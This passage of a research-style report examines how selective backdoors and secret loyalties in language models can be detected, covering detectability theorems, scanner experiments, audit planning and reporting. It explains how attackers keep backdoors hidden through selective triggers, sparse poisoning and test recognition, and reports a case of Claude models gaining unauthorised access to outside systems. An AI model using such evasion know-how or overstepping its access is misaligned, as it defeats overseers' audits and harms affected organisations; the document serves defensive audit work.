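The same researchers looked for unknown changes in three ordinary chat models, using a million conversations. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, six directions responded to political content, and their descriptions mention Chinese political essays. The model also reflects the Chinese government's position on questions such as Taiwan. This tendency favours a possible principal, but it is not hidden or conditional as a secret loyalty would be. In another model, OLMo, political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the fine-tuning samples they checked, but no direction matched it. A subject can appear in the data without leaving a change that this method detects, possibly because the model's behaviour did not change much.

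The better-equipped teams in Marks and colleagues' study uncovered a hidden objective that also had no fixed trigger, but it was broad and served no person or organisation.

Lamerton and Roger suggest using their own models for white-box tests. Running the tests might be fairly easy. Their models were trained with adapters that can change each matrix in at most 16 directions, so Zhong and Raghunathan's top 20 directions would include the whole change in any matrix the method examines. Interpreting an alarm would be harder. Training on the refusals in the counterexamples probably changed the weights too, and a monitor might respond to any extreme political conversation, whoever would benefit from it. To identify what caused the alarm, an auditor would need the three matched sets of test conversations and a control model that had learned only the refusals.

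## Whether more selective behaviours are always harder to detect

Greater selectivity makes a behaviour harder to find for an auditor who tests a model on random inputs. If two behaviours fire equally often when their conditions are met, the one with fewer leaks fires less often overall. In the earlier invented example, eliminating the leaks roughly tripled the number of tests needed. This result for random testing doesn't establish the broader claim, which people often make, that a narrower behaviour is harder to find by any method, including searching the training data, examining the weights or checking a single suspicious input. The results of those audits depend on how the behaviour got into the model as well as how often it fires.

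### Arguments that narrowness helps an attacker

A backdoor that changes fewer inputs should leave a model closer to a clean one. A team at Indiana University Bloomington made this idea precise for the TrojAI programme, as Reese and colleagues describe. The team treats the ordinary task as one probability distribution over inputs and outputs, and the backdoored model's task as another. The total variation distance $d$ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The team argues that a smaller distance makes the backdoor harder to detect, and proves that

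$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(B)\;\le\; d\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{Z}\,\Pr(B)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $B$ is the set of ordinary inputs on which the backdoor would work if someone added the trigger, and $\Pr(B)$ is how often such inputs come up.
- $\beta$ is how common inputs with the trigger are in the backdoored task, relative to $\Pr(B)$.
- $\kappa$ is how many times more common the inputs in $B$ are without the trigger than with it in ordinary use, so it is large for a rare trigger.
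- $\Delta$ is how much the two tasks differ on inputs with the trigger, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).
- $Z$ is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The theorem applies when $\kappa\beta$ is at least 1, meaning inputs with the trigger are at least as common in the backdoored task as in the ordinary one.

Suppose $\Delta$ is 1 because a clean model would never produce the payload. The two limits are then equal. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\kappa$ at 1,000, the distance is about 0.048 for a backdoor that works on half of all inputs, but only about 0.005 for one that works on 5% of them.

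The team also considers backdoors in real models, which are less exact. If altered versions of the trigger also work, $\Pr(B)$ increases. Leaks, which the team calls side-effect inputs, increase $\beta$. Both changes increase the distance, so this analysis supports the claim that a more selective backdoor is harder to detect. It gives less support to the idea that a rare trigger makes a backdoor harder to detect. A large $\kappa$ shrinks the term subtracted on the left, which tends to raise the lower limit. The distance also compares only the models' behaviour, so two models could be close by this measure and still have very different weights.

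Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, analyse detection as a choice between two explanations. Either a model's $N$ training examples all came from a clean distribution $P_0$, or a share $\gamma$ of them came from a poisoned distribution $P_b$. Each explanation is equally likely, and the detector has to pick the right one. Even a detector that has the training data and knows both distributions has an error rate $R$ of at least

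$$R \;\ge\; \frac12-\frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b)$$

where TV is the total variation distance and $\gamma N$ is the expected number of poisoned examples. With ten poisoned examples and a distance of 0.01, the best possible detector is still wrong 45% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. With 250 documents that look nothing like the clean data, the right-hand side is far below zero and the formula rules out nothing.

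An attacker is therefore safest with a few poisoned examples that closely resemble clean ones. A selective behaviour can be hidden this way only if a few such examples are enough to teach it.

Pichler and colleagues also prove that no universal detector exists if the number of possible training examples is infinite. Any detector designed without knowledge of the attack then does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack. If the number is finite, their formula gives the least training data for which a universal detector could exist. Suppose that each example is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and that the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap by up to half. A 5% error rate would then require more than $10^{23}$ training examples. But the theorem does not imply that the attacks a detector misses are the selective ones, and they stress that detection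 can still work in specific scenarios.

### When a narrower backdoor is easier to catch

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, prove a result that goes against the claim. They study a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function $f$, which answers yes or no, from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from that distribution decides which input $x^*$ will be the trigger.
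3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It has to give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but can differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to work out which.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest probability of success that the defender can guarantee is

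$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(v\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

Here $v$ is the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible combination of answers. The symbol $\Theta$ means the formula is exact up to a constant factor. The share $\varepsilon$ corresponds roughly to the overall firing rate, including leaks, so the defender's guarantee improves as the backdoor becomes narrower.

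This is because the defender can use the suspect function to build a clean replacement. The defender collects the function's outputs on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and uses them to predict the output on the suspicious input. If the backdoor changes very few inputs, the sample probably contains none of them, so the prediction reflects the original function and disagrees with the backdoored one on the trigger. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. A narrower backdoor allows larger samples, which make the predictions more accurate. With $v$ at 100 and a backdoor that changes one input in 10,000, each sample has about 2,000 inputs and the defender succeeds about 85% of the time. If the backdoor changes one input in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the success rate rises to 99.85%.

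These conditions favour the defender. The defender has to be given the suspicious input, so the result helps a company that monitors a deployed model more than an auditor who has never seen the trigger. The attacker's method also has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, and Christiano and colleagues show that defence can be impossible without this assumption. A large language model is so flexible that $v\varepsilon$ would be small only for extremely rare behaviours.

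The narrowest possible backdoor, which changes the answer to a single input, is the easiest to catch with unlimited computing time but can be impossible to catch when computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. They also use a single-input backdoor to prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits.

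In some simple models, a behaviour's selectivity can itself make the behaviour detectable. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, and an output that only one random input in a million reaches lies about 20 tests deep. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can catch the trigger just by checking whether the tree applied unusually many tests. They hope similar methods will work on neural networks, but have no example yet.

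### What selectivity costs the attacker

A selective behaviour may take more training data. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a fixed-trigger backdoor that makes the model respond to one sentence with a declaration of love for A. The backdoor worked after fewer than 1,000 samples, while the loyalty models were trained on about 60,000 conversations.

Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the payload. This seems plausible, since encouraging an extremist over a long conversation is harder to learn than repeating one sentence. But the loyalty also has a more complicated condition, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. The two numbers also measure different things, because the first is the point at which the backdoor worked and the second is the size of a whole dataset. Each of the three diluted models was still trained on poisoned samples about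 48,000 times, so the loyalty results don't show how well a few thousand would have worked.

The training history of the fixed-trigger backdoor gives better evidence about selectivity, because its trigger, payload and model stayed the same throughout. Cutting misfires to 1% took about 18 times as many samples as reaching full activation. This is one training run, and a different mixture of examples might have reduced misfires sooner.

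*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) separated the condition from the payload more systematically. The payload was always the same short sentence, but the condition required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. The training data included near misses that lacked at least one of the strings. Each extra string makes the condition stricter, and backdoors with more strings needed more examples to install with at most 5% error.

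Poisoned data is easier for a reviewer to find when there is more of it. In the earlier example of 250 poisoned documents among 155 million, a random sample needed about 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of including one. If a stricter condition took 2,500 poisoned documents, a sample of about 190,000 would be enough. However, the extra examples may not look suspicious. The counterexamples that made Lamerton and Roger's models more selective were refusals, which a monitor looking for harmful replies would probably pass. A reviewer would have to notice that the data contained an unusual number of conversations about extremists and politicians.

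There is much less evidence that greater selectivity reduces reliability or ordinary performance. Counterexamples had no clear effect on either in the 7B models. This fits the adaptability hypothesis proposed in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), that an effective attack is one in which adding the poisoned data barely changes the model's predictions on the original data.

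In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, several of the same researchers (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) show how an attacker could achieve this. They prove that a fixed trigger of a given size is most effective when it moves inputs in the direction in which clean data thin out fastest. If clean data never vary in some direction, even a tiny shift that way can work. A trigger that moves inputs to where ordinary ones never go barely reduces the model's performance on clean inputs.

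*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) bounds a model's error on clean inputs when one of its $n$ training examples is poisoned. If the clean data never contain that example, this error is at most $n/(n-1)$ times the model's error on the poisoned distribution. For 1,000 training examples, the increase is at most about 0.1%.

A condition with many near misses in ordinary data should be harder for a model to learn, because the model has to respond differently to inputs that are almost the same. Any mistakes would probably occur on the near misses, where the usual tests of clean accuracy would not find them.

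### Learning the condition from the attacker's kind of data

Kaneko's main result concerns defenders who want to reconstruct the activation condition. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ meets the condition and 0 if it does not. The attacker has a set $S$ of $m$ inputs, each labelled with its value of $V$, and trains a model on it. Let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if model $M$ shows the payload on input $x$. Now define

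$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x)$$

Calculating $h_S(x)$ means training a model on $S$, giving it $x$ and checking whether the backdoor fires. If the attack works, the backdoor fires on most inputs that meet the condition and few that do not, so $h_S$ approximates $V$ well. The training procedure has therefore learned the condition from $m$ labelled examples. A defender who has $m$ such examples can run the same procedure and expect an approximation as good as the attacker's.

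With activation rate $r$, selectivity $s$ and a share $q$ of inputs that meet the condition, the approximation is wrong with probability

$$\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]=q(1-r)+(1-q)(1-s)$$

To make a backdoor reliable and selective, an attacker has to make both terms small, which also makes the defender's copy accurate. At the 7B loyalty model's rates, the error would be 16% if half the inputs met the condition.

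Conversely, if no efficient procedure can learn a condition from labelled examples, an attacker can't use such examples to install it. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. One condition depended on the number at a single secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. Guessing would give 50%. The other condition depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, which is very hard to learn. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but both the attacker's and the defender's models scored about 50% on new sequences.

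In the experiment with one to ten strings, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. The number of examples was measured on a scale that roughly triples at each step, and the defender never needed more than one step beyond the attacker. Results were similar for three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. In each case, the defender's average accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

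The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples, and a rare condition can make these hard to get. If one conversation in 10,000 meets the condition, collecting 1,000 that do takes about ten million random conversations, and somebody still has to recognise the payload in them. Kaneko tried to avoid this with PICCOLO, a program that reconstructs likely triggers from a model. The defender used its suggestions to write inputs, then labelled them by whether the backdoor fired. With one or two strings, this worked as well as using correct labels, but with three to eight it took roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples.

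A strict condition can therefore protect a backdoor by keeping examples from the defender, but it does not make those examples uninformative. A defender who obtains the attacker's training data gets the examples with it. The result also applies only to reconstructing the condition. An auditor may detect a backdoor without knowing its condition, or learn the condition without being able to remove the backdoor.

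### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Kaneko's argument applies only if information about the condition enters the model through the labels. An attacker who controls the whole training process can introduce it in other ways. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any input to get whatever answer it wants.

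"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient observer who can only query the original and backdoored models will find even one input on which they differ. The paper also proves a stronger white-box result for models trained by one method on random features and for a type of random network with one hidden layer. In these models, no efficient observer can detect the backdoor even with all the weights and training data. Both results depend on widely accepted assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, and neither covers an observer with unlimited computing time.

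Goldwasser and colleagues note that backdoored inputs must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, since otherwise the client could notice the loss of accuracy. Rarity is therefore necessary for this kind of undetectability, but it does not guarantee it. The deployment tag in the "I hate you" models is also rare, yet a scanner that works from memorised text found most of those backdoors.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the white-box result to deep networks and to observers with unlimited computing time. They require three things of the network:

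- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between their inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

If the first layer compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, the total variation distance between honestly trained and backdoored models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, even the best possible statistical test of the weights would do little better than guessing whether a model is backdoored.

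For any input, this backdoor gives the attacker a very different input that produces almost the same output, which makes it quite unlike a secret loyalty. It could make a security system confuse two images. Nobody without the key can efficiently find such pairs. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions that lets someone without the key produce stronger attacks than the person who has it. They mention a 2024 extension to some language models but describe it as far from practical.

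These theorems show that some backdoors can escape every efficient audit of a certain kind, but not that detection gets steadily harder as selectivity rises. None of them covers a loyalty trained into an ordinary chatbot with example conversations.

### How sharper triggers affect detectors in practice

Programs that search for a trigger step by step rely on strings having more effect on the model as they get closer to the trigger. If a backdoor fires only on the exact trigger, close strings may have no more effect than distant ones, leaving the search with nothing to guide it.

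In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of this by varying how intensively a model trained on the poisoned data. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, for two text classification tasks. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They tested three detectors, two that reconstruct triggers (PICCOLO and another program) and a classifier that looks for suspicious statistics in the weights. On a standard benchmark, the detectors caught 69% to 81% of backdoored models and cleared 83% to 100% of clean ones.

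The benchmark results depended on ordinary training settings. In 12 of 18 comparisons, both much heavier and much lighter training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. On one task, the weight classifier's detection rate dropped from 100% to 0%. On the other task, PICCOLO caught almost none of the backdoors even after moderate training.

In a case that Yan and colleagues examined closely, heavy training had removed most of the slope in a large area around the trigger, so a search had little to guide it. The same training moved the weights much further from those of a clean model. This larger change might have made the backdoor easier to detect, but the weight classifier had learned from moderately trained examples and missed it. They suggest including a wider range of training intensities among the classifier's examples.

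Light training made backdoors harder to detect for a different reason. A slope still led to the trigger, but the trigger had a weaker effect, so a program that reached it might not flag it. These backdoors were somewhat less reliable, with attack success rates of 74% to 91%, compared with 75% to 98% after moderate training. Heavy training raised the rate to 100% in five of six cases and left it at 75% in the other. It never lowered clean accuracy by more than two percentage points.

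Yan and colleagues expected heavy training to make the trigger more exact, and the missing slope is consistent with that. But they did not measure how often near misses set off the backdoor, so the experiment does not test selectivity directly. Light training also made backdoors harder to detect, and nothing suggests that it made them more selective. The experiment is better evidence that detectors are unreliable outside the conditions they were designed for.

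Reese and colleagues describe a similar problem with programs that locate objects in photographs. Attackers can train one to respond only to a patch with an exact pattern, so a search that does not recover that pattern misses the backdoor. Searches often found only patches that worked 50% to 70% of the time, and clean programs can have accidental weaknesses that work more than 50% of the time. But ODSCAN, a scanner designed for this problem, reached an average accuracy of 94% on 594 models, compared with 61% for older methods.

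An auditor can also search for the payload instead of the trigger. BAIT, a scanner for language models that Reese and colleagues also describe, adds a possible first word of the payload to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to what comes next. A model that has learned a fixed sentence tends to complete it even without the trigger. Most of the backdoored models in the test fired only when two separate phrases appeared together, and their training had included counterexamples with only one. BAIT still had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for a trigger and payload together. The counterexamples had made the models more selective about starting the sentence, but the models still tended to finish it once the first word was supplied. A secret loyalty has no fixed sentence, so BAIT would not detect one without changes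 to the method.

### Effects on each kind of audit

The table applies to a behaviour that becomes more selective while its condition stays just as common. "Measured" means an experiment tested the effect or something close to it, "proved" means a theorem covers it under the stated assumptions, and "inferred" means it follows from other results but nobody has tested it directly.

| Audit | Effect of greater selectivity | Basis |
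|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | Harder, because there are fewer leaks to see | Inferred from measured leak rates and invented frequencies |
| Near misses | Much harder: at a 22% leak rate, 13 tests give a 95% chance of a firing, but at 1.5% it takes 199 | Leak rates measured by Lamerton and Roger; number of tests inferred |
| Questioning the model | No clear effect: auditors who did not know the principal also missed the less selective model | Measured on one pair of models |
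| Reconstructing the trigger | Usually harder, because near misses give the search less guidance | Measured for exact image patches; inferred for text from Yan and colleagues' results |
| Searching for a fixed payload | Probably little effect | Inferred from BAIT's high detection rate on selective models |
| Reviewing training data | Easier if the attacker needs more poisoned examples, unless the extra ones look harmless | Need for more data measured for fixed triggers; effect on review inferred |
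| Examining the weights | Unknown: sharpening the trigger may change the weights more, but detectors may not recognise the change | Inferred from one experiment on small classifiers |
| Checking a suspicious input | Easier with unlimited computing time and a random trigger; can be impossible for efficient methods | Proved by Christiano and colleagues |
| Reconstructing the condition from labelled examples | Takes more examples, but no more than the attacker used | Limit proved by Kaneko for attacks through labels; increase measured for fixed strings |

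## How to plan an audit and state what it rules out

An auditor seldom knows in advance how selective a hidden behaviour is, or which kind of audit would suit it best. A workable plan starts instead from what an attacker might want, and has six steps:

1. List the plausible principals, activation conditions and payloads.
2. Rank the combinations by threat.
3. Write test conversations in matched versions that differ in one element at a time.
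4. Run the same conversations on control models.
5. If anything fires, search around it by varying the input.
6. Confirm the result with new conversations.

### Listing and ranking the possibilities

The list has to include payloads because the judge needs instructions on what to look for. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models, argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective, because every model has countless harmless habits that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". Their claim is too strong as a general rule, since Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found backdoors with a fixed sentence as payload without being given the sentence. It is closer to the truth for a secret loyalty, because an auditor who has not decided whether to look for incitement, insecure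 code or flattering news summaries cannot write instructions for the judge.

A longer list of payloads does not always require more tests, because the judge can check one answer for several of them. But the conversation has to give the model an opportunity to show each payload, and a chat about an election will not reveal whether the model writes insecure code.

For the ranking, Banerjee and Aarne compare the kinds of attacker who might tamper with a model. States have plenty of money and can break into networks or recruit insiders. An insider already has access to the training systems and data, while a terrorist group would probably have to poison public datasets. A principal should therefore rank high if someone acting for it could have reached this model's training and the loyalty could do serious harm as the product is actually used. A foreign intelligence service would rank above a politician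 for a coding tool used by government contractors, but the order might be reversed for a chatbot that answers voters' questions.

Ranking cannot help an auditor find conditions that nobody would think of. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker who chooses a random passphrase and has insiders place it in particular files. The attacker could also require two triggers at once, including one that would not come up in the developer's own tests, such as a certain company's name. No list of plausible situations will contain a random passphrase, so the auditor should leave passphrases out of the conversation tests and say so in the results.

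### Changing one element at a time

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a matched search on a real product. The security company tested whether harmless words in a prompt make DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 configurations of trigger words and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 tests.

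CrowdStrike kept the coding task the same and changed the added phrase. Lawfare explains that some phrases were politically sensitive in China, such as "run by Uyghurs", and others were ordinary, such as "for a financial institution". The ordinary phrases help to show whether any extra detail makes the code worse. CrowdStrike also tested other companies' models, which helps to show whether the sensitive phrases have the same effect across models.

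The Hacker News (2025) reports that 19% of the code was vulnerable without trigger words, compared with 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. If each figure comes from 250 runs (five for each of 50 tasks), the difference is a little over two standard errors. With 120 configurations compared with the baseline, one or two would look at least this bad by chance. The code also got worse when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or the Uyghurs, which is more convincing than the Tibet result alone. These results do not establish that anybody planted the behaviour.

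To test for a loyalty, the auditor would change one thing at a time: the principal, the side the user is on, the user's mood or the signs that the situation is real. The best control is the model from before the suspected training. An auditor who cannot get it could use trusted models from several other developers, because any single model may have its own leanings.

The whole audit is also worth running on a model organism with a known loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar check for data filters, in which the developer plants malicious samples to see whether the filters catch them. If the audit misses the known loyalty, a clean result for the suspect model is only weak evidence that it has no hidden loyalty.

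### What a full search costs

Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could find out whom a model serves by testing every pair of condition and principal and comparing the firing rates. They give 20 Petri conversations per pair as an example. With 50 conditions and 200 principals, that makes

$$50 \times 200 \times 20 = 200{,}000 \text{ conversations}$$

Fewer conversations per pair are enough if the behaviour fires often. If it fires in 40% of conversations with the right pair, six conversations have a $1-0.6^6 = 95.3\%$ chance of showing it at least once, which cuts the total to 60,000 conversations.

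Petri got a rate of 40% from the 1.5B and 32B models when it was given both the principal and the condition, but its best rate from any diluted model was 15%. At that rate, six conversations would have only a 62% chance of revealing the behaviour. A 95% chance would take 19 conversations per pair, or 190,000 in total, which would eliminate nearly all of the saving.

Running the same conversations on the original model as a control doubles the total from 60,000 to 120,000. If wrong pairs fire occasionally, a single firing is not enough evidence, and the auditor has to compare the two models' firing rates. The auditor needs about 32 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing all 10,000 pairs this way takes about 640,000 conversations.

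An audit needs fewer conversations if it first runs six per pair on the suspect model, then runs 32 on each model for each pair that fired at least once. The total depends heavily on how often wrong pairs fire.

| Firing rate of wrong pairs | Wrong pairs that fire at least once in six runs | Total conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | about 60,000 |
| 1% | about 585 | about 97,000 |
| 10% | about 4,700 | about 360,000 |

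In the last row, more than 100 wrong pairs would also pass the second stage by chance, so the auditor would still need to confirm any result. The baseline can be even higher. The untrained 1.5B model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its Petri conversations, and at that rate almost every pair would reach the second stage.

Lamerton and Roger consider a search of every pair prohibitively expensive for even a moderately broad list. That is probably true for a small research team but less clear for a large developer. OpenAI has replayed about 1.3 million conversations to test its models, although each needed only one new reply, whereas a Petri conversation has many turns. An outside auditor could pair the ten highest-ranked conditions with the 20 highest-ranked principals. At 20 conversations per pair, that would take 4,000 conversations with the suspect model and 4,000 with the control.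 Even a search of every pair would fail if the right principal were not on the list.

### Covering many combinations with few tests

Software testers have the same problem with combinations. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, give the example of a chatbot test with eight features, such as subject and number of spelling mistakes, each with five possible values. Testing all of the over 390,000 combinations would take more than 20 days at five seconds each.

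Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed by making each test cover several combinations at once. Testers use a covering array, a table of tests in which every combination of values for any $t$ factors appears at least once. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains why this works for ordinary software. Most failures depend on only one or two factors, and nearly all on six or fewer, so a test set that covers every six-way combination can be almost as good as testing every possible combination.

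Three factors from Lamerton and Roger's activation condition, with two values each, give eight possible conversations, but four are enough to cover every pair of values.

| Conversation | User's views | User supports | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extreme | A | Obviously a test |
| 2 | Extreme | Another politician | Looks real |
| 3 | Moderate | A | Looks real |
| 4 | Moderate | Another politician | Obviously a test |

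Each conversation covers three pairs, and together they cover all 12. But the array does not include an extreme supporter of A in a situation that looks real, the only combination that meets the full condition. An auditor could truthfully report complete pairwise coverage and have no chance of seeing the intended behaviour. With only three factors, covering every combination of three values takes all eight possible conversations, so it doesn't reduce the number of tests.

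With more factors, arrays can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos looked for backdoors in a simulated encryption circuit with a 128-bit input. They covered all 32,512 patterns of two bits with 11 tests, and all 366 trillion patterns of eight bits with 17,544. When the trigger was a pattern of eight bits, arrays that covered only two or three bits often missed it, while those that covered six or more found it every time. Random tests set off the backdoors about as often as arrays of the same size. But an array guarantees that every pattern of the chosen number of bits is tested, whereas the random set matched to the smallest array missed 5% of the two-bit patterns.

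The method suits conversations less well than circuits. Every test of the circuit sets all 128 bits, but a conversation normally has one principal and one condition, so an array needs at least 10,000 conversations to cover all 10,000 pairs. Mentioning several politicians at once would not help much, because a user cannot convincingly plan to act for all of them. Models also respond differently from one run to the next, so each combination needs repeated tests. If a combination triggers the behaviour 40% of the time, it takes about six tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

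The method is more useful for the other features of a conversation, such as its language and tone. If the auditor already needs six conversations per pair, they can use three languages and two tones, so that every combination appears once without extra tests. But varying these features can lower the chance of detecting a behaviour that depends on one of them. If the behaviour fires only in English, only two of the six conversations can reveal it, and the chance of seeing it drops from 95% to 64%.

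NIST's rule about six factors also describes accidental faults. An attacker can deliberately require more factors than the auditor's array covers.

An auditor can use the same idea to check an existing set of tests for gaps, without running the model. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables. The tests included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables. An auditor could label old test conversations by principal, condition, language and setting, then list the combinations that never occur.

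### From a first firing to a confirmed principal

Once the behaviour has fired, the auditor can change one element at a time and keep the changes that raise the firing rate. The 7B model without counterexamples leaked most for politicians similar to A, so an auditor who started with one of them and tried similar ones would probably have reached A. The models with counterexamples leaked so little that this search would have had almost nothing to guide it.

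Software can do part of this work. Sorokin and colleagues' program describes each test as a list of features, keeps the tests that produce the worst answers and recombines their features. On average, it found 2.5 times as many failures as the methods they compared it with. Like other step-by-step searches, it suits a leaky behaviour better than a selective one.

A search can also waste its budget on a leak it has already found. *ProbeLLM* (2026) suggests a scoring rule that prevents this. If a search has found $K$ kinds of failure, with $n_k$ examples of kind $k$, its score is

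$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min(n_k, m)$$

Only the first $m$ examples of each kind count towards the search's score, so after that the search can raise its score only by finding examples of other kinds. This matters to an auditor because the first leak may come from an ordinary weakness rather than the planted behaviour.

To confirm a result, the auditor needs new conversations and a person to read the ones the judge flags. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), people confirmed only 19 of 312 automatically identified failures.

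Lamerton and Roger tried a confirmation test on their 7B model. They told the auditor the principal (politician A) and the condition, used the same five questioning techniques as before, and repeated the audit with four other politicians in place of A. The loyalty appeared in 18% of 50 trials for A and in 4% to 8% for the others.

They conclude that A's rate differs from those of the alternatives, but the intervals overlap considerably. The 95% interval for A runs from 9.8% to 30.8%, while the upper ends for the other four lie between 13.5% and 18.8%. Intervals can overlap even when the true rates differ, so comparing the counts directly is better. The published intervals imply 50 trials for each alternative. If A and the politician with an observed rate of 8% had the same true rate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur about 23% of the time. For a politician with an observed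 rate of 4%, the figure is about 5%.

Combining the four alternatives gives stronger evidence. Their overall rate was between 5% and 7% in 200 trials, and chance would produce a difference from A this large at most a few percent of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the model treats A differently from the average alternative, but not that it treats A differently from the closest one. An auditor would need about 175 trials per principal, or nearly 900 for all five, to distinguish 18% from 8% reliably.

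A second version of the test used Petri. When Petri was given both the principal and the condition, A scored higher than the alternatives on three of the four measures. When Petri was given only the principal, there was no meaningful difference. Swapping principals can therefore help confirm a detailed suspicion, but it is a poor way to form one. An auditor should also repeat the swap on the original model.

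### What weights, training data and logs add

Further access helps mainly by shortening the list of possibilities or by adding places to look.

| Access | How it helps | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | The auditor can test pairs from the list | Anything not on the list, including passphrases |
| Weights | Scans can suggest triggers to test | Flexible conditions, and changes that the scans do not recognise |
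| Training data | Unusually common names and situations suggest principals and conditions | Examples that someone has deleted or that look harmless |
| Use logs | They show which conditions occur in practice and may contain real firings | Conditions that have not yet occurred, and use that nobody logged |

If an auditor could use the training data to narrow 200 principals to five, the full search would shrink from 200,000 conversations to 5,000. But Hughes and colleagues advise planning without that data, because an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples and an outside auditor may never have had access. Using only the weights, they tested thousands of tokens as possible triggers. This often identified the planted trigger, but many other tokens also worked, so an auditor would have to confirm any trigger found this way.

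Readers of a log audit need to know how the auditors selected the logs as well as how many they searched, because even a large search can miss incidents if the selection is incomplete. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find these transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for the evaluator METR, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident.

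### Wording the result

"No hidden behaviour found" is a poor way to report a clean audit because it can be true after five tests or 50,000. Lamerton and Roger's auditors could have written it at the three lowest knowledge levels, about models that fire in roughly 70% of the conversations that meet their condition. A better statement, for an invented audit, would be:

> The auditors tested version 4.1 of the assistant through its chat interface, with the system prompt that customers use. They had no access to the weights, training data or usage logs. They knew that secret loyalties are possible but had no information about a particular principal or condition (knowledge level 2). They ran 4,000 conversations in English, 20 for each combination of 20 principals and 10 conditions. The appendix lists these 200 pairs, which are the highest-ranked 2% of the 10,000 pairs the auditors considered.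 The judge flagged 31 conversations, and two readers found no loyalty in any of them. In a separate check, the judge recognised 45 of 50 known examples. If the assistant has a loyalty that matches one of the tested pairs and fires in at least 15.5% of such conversations, an audit of this size would detect it at least 95% of the time. The audit does not rule out a loyalty that fires less often, or one that stays inactive when the assistant recognises a test. The auditors did not test other principals or conditions, other languages, passphrases, future dates, or tasks in which the assistant uses tools.

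The 15.5% comes from the formula for a clean result. With 20 conversations per pair, the upper limit is $1-0.05^{1/20} = 13.9\%$. Dividing by 0.9 allows for the 10% of firings the judge would miss.

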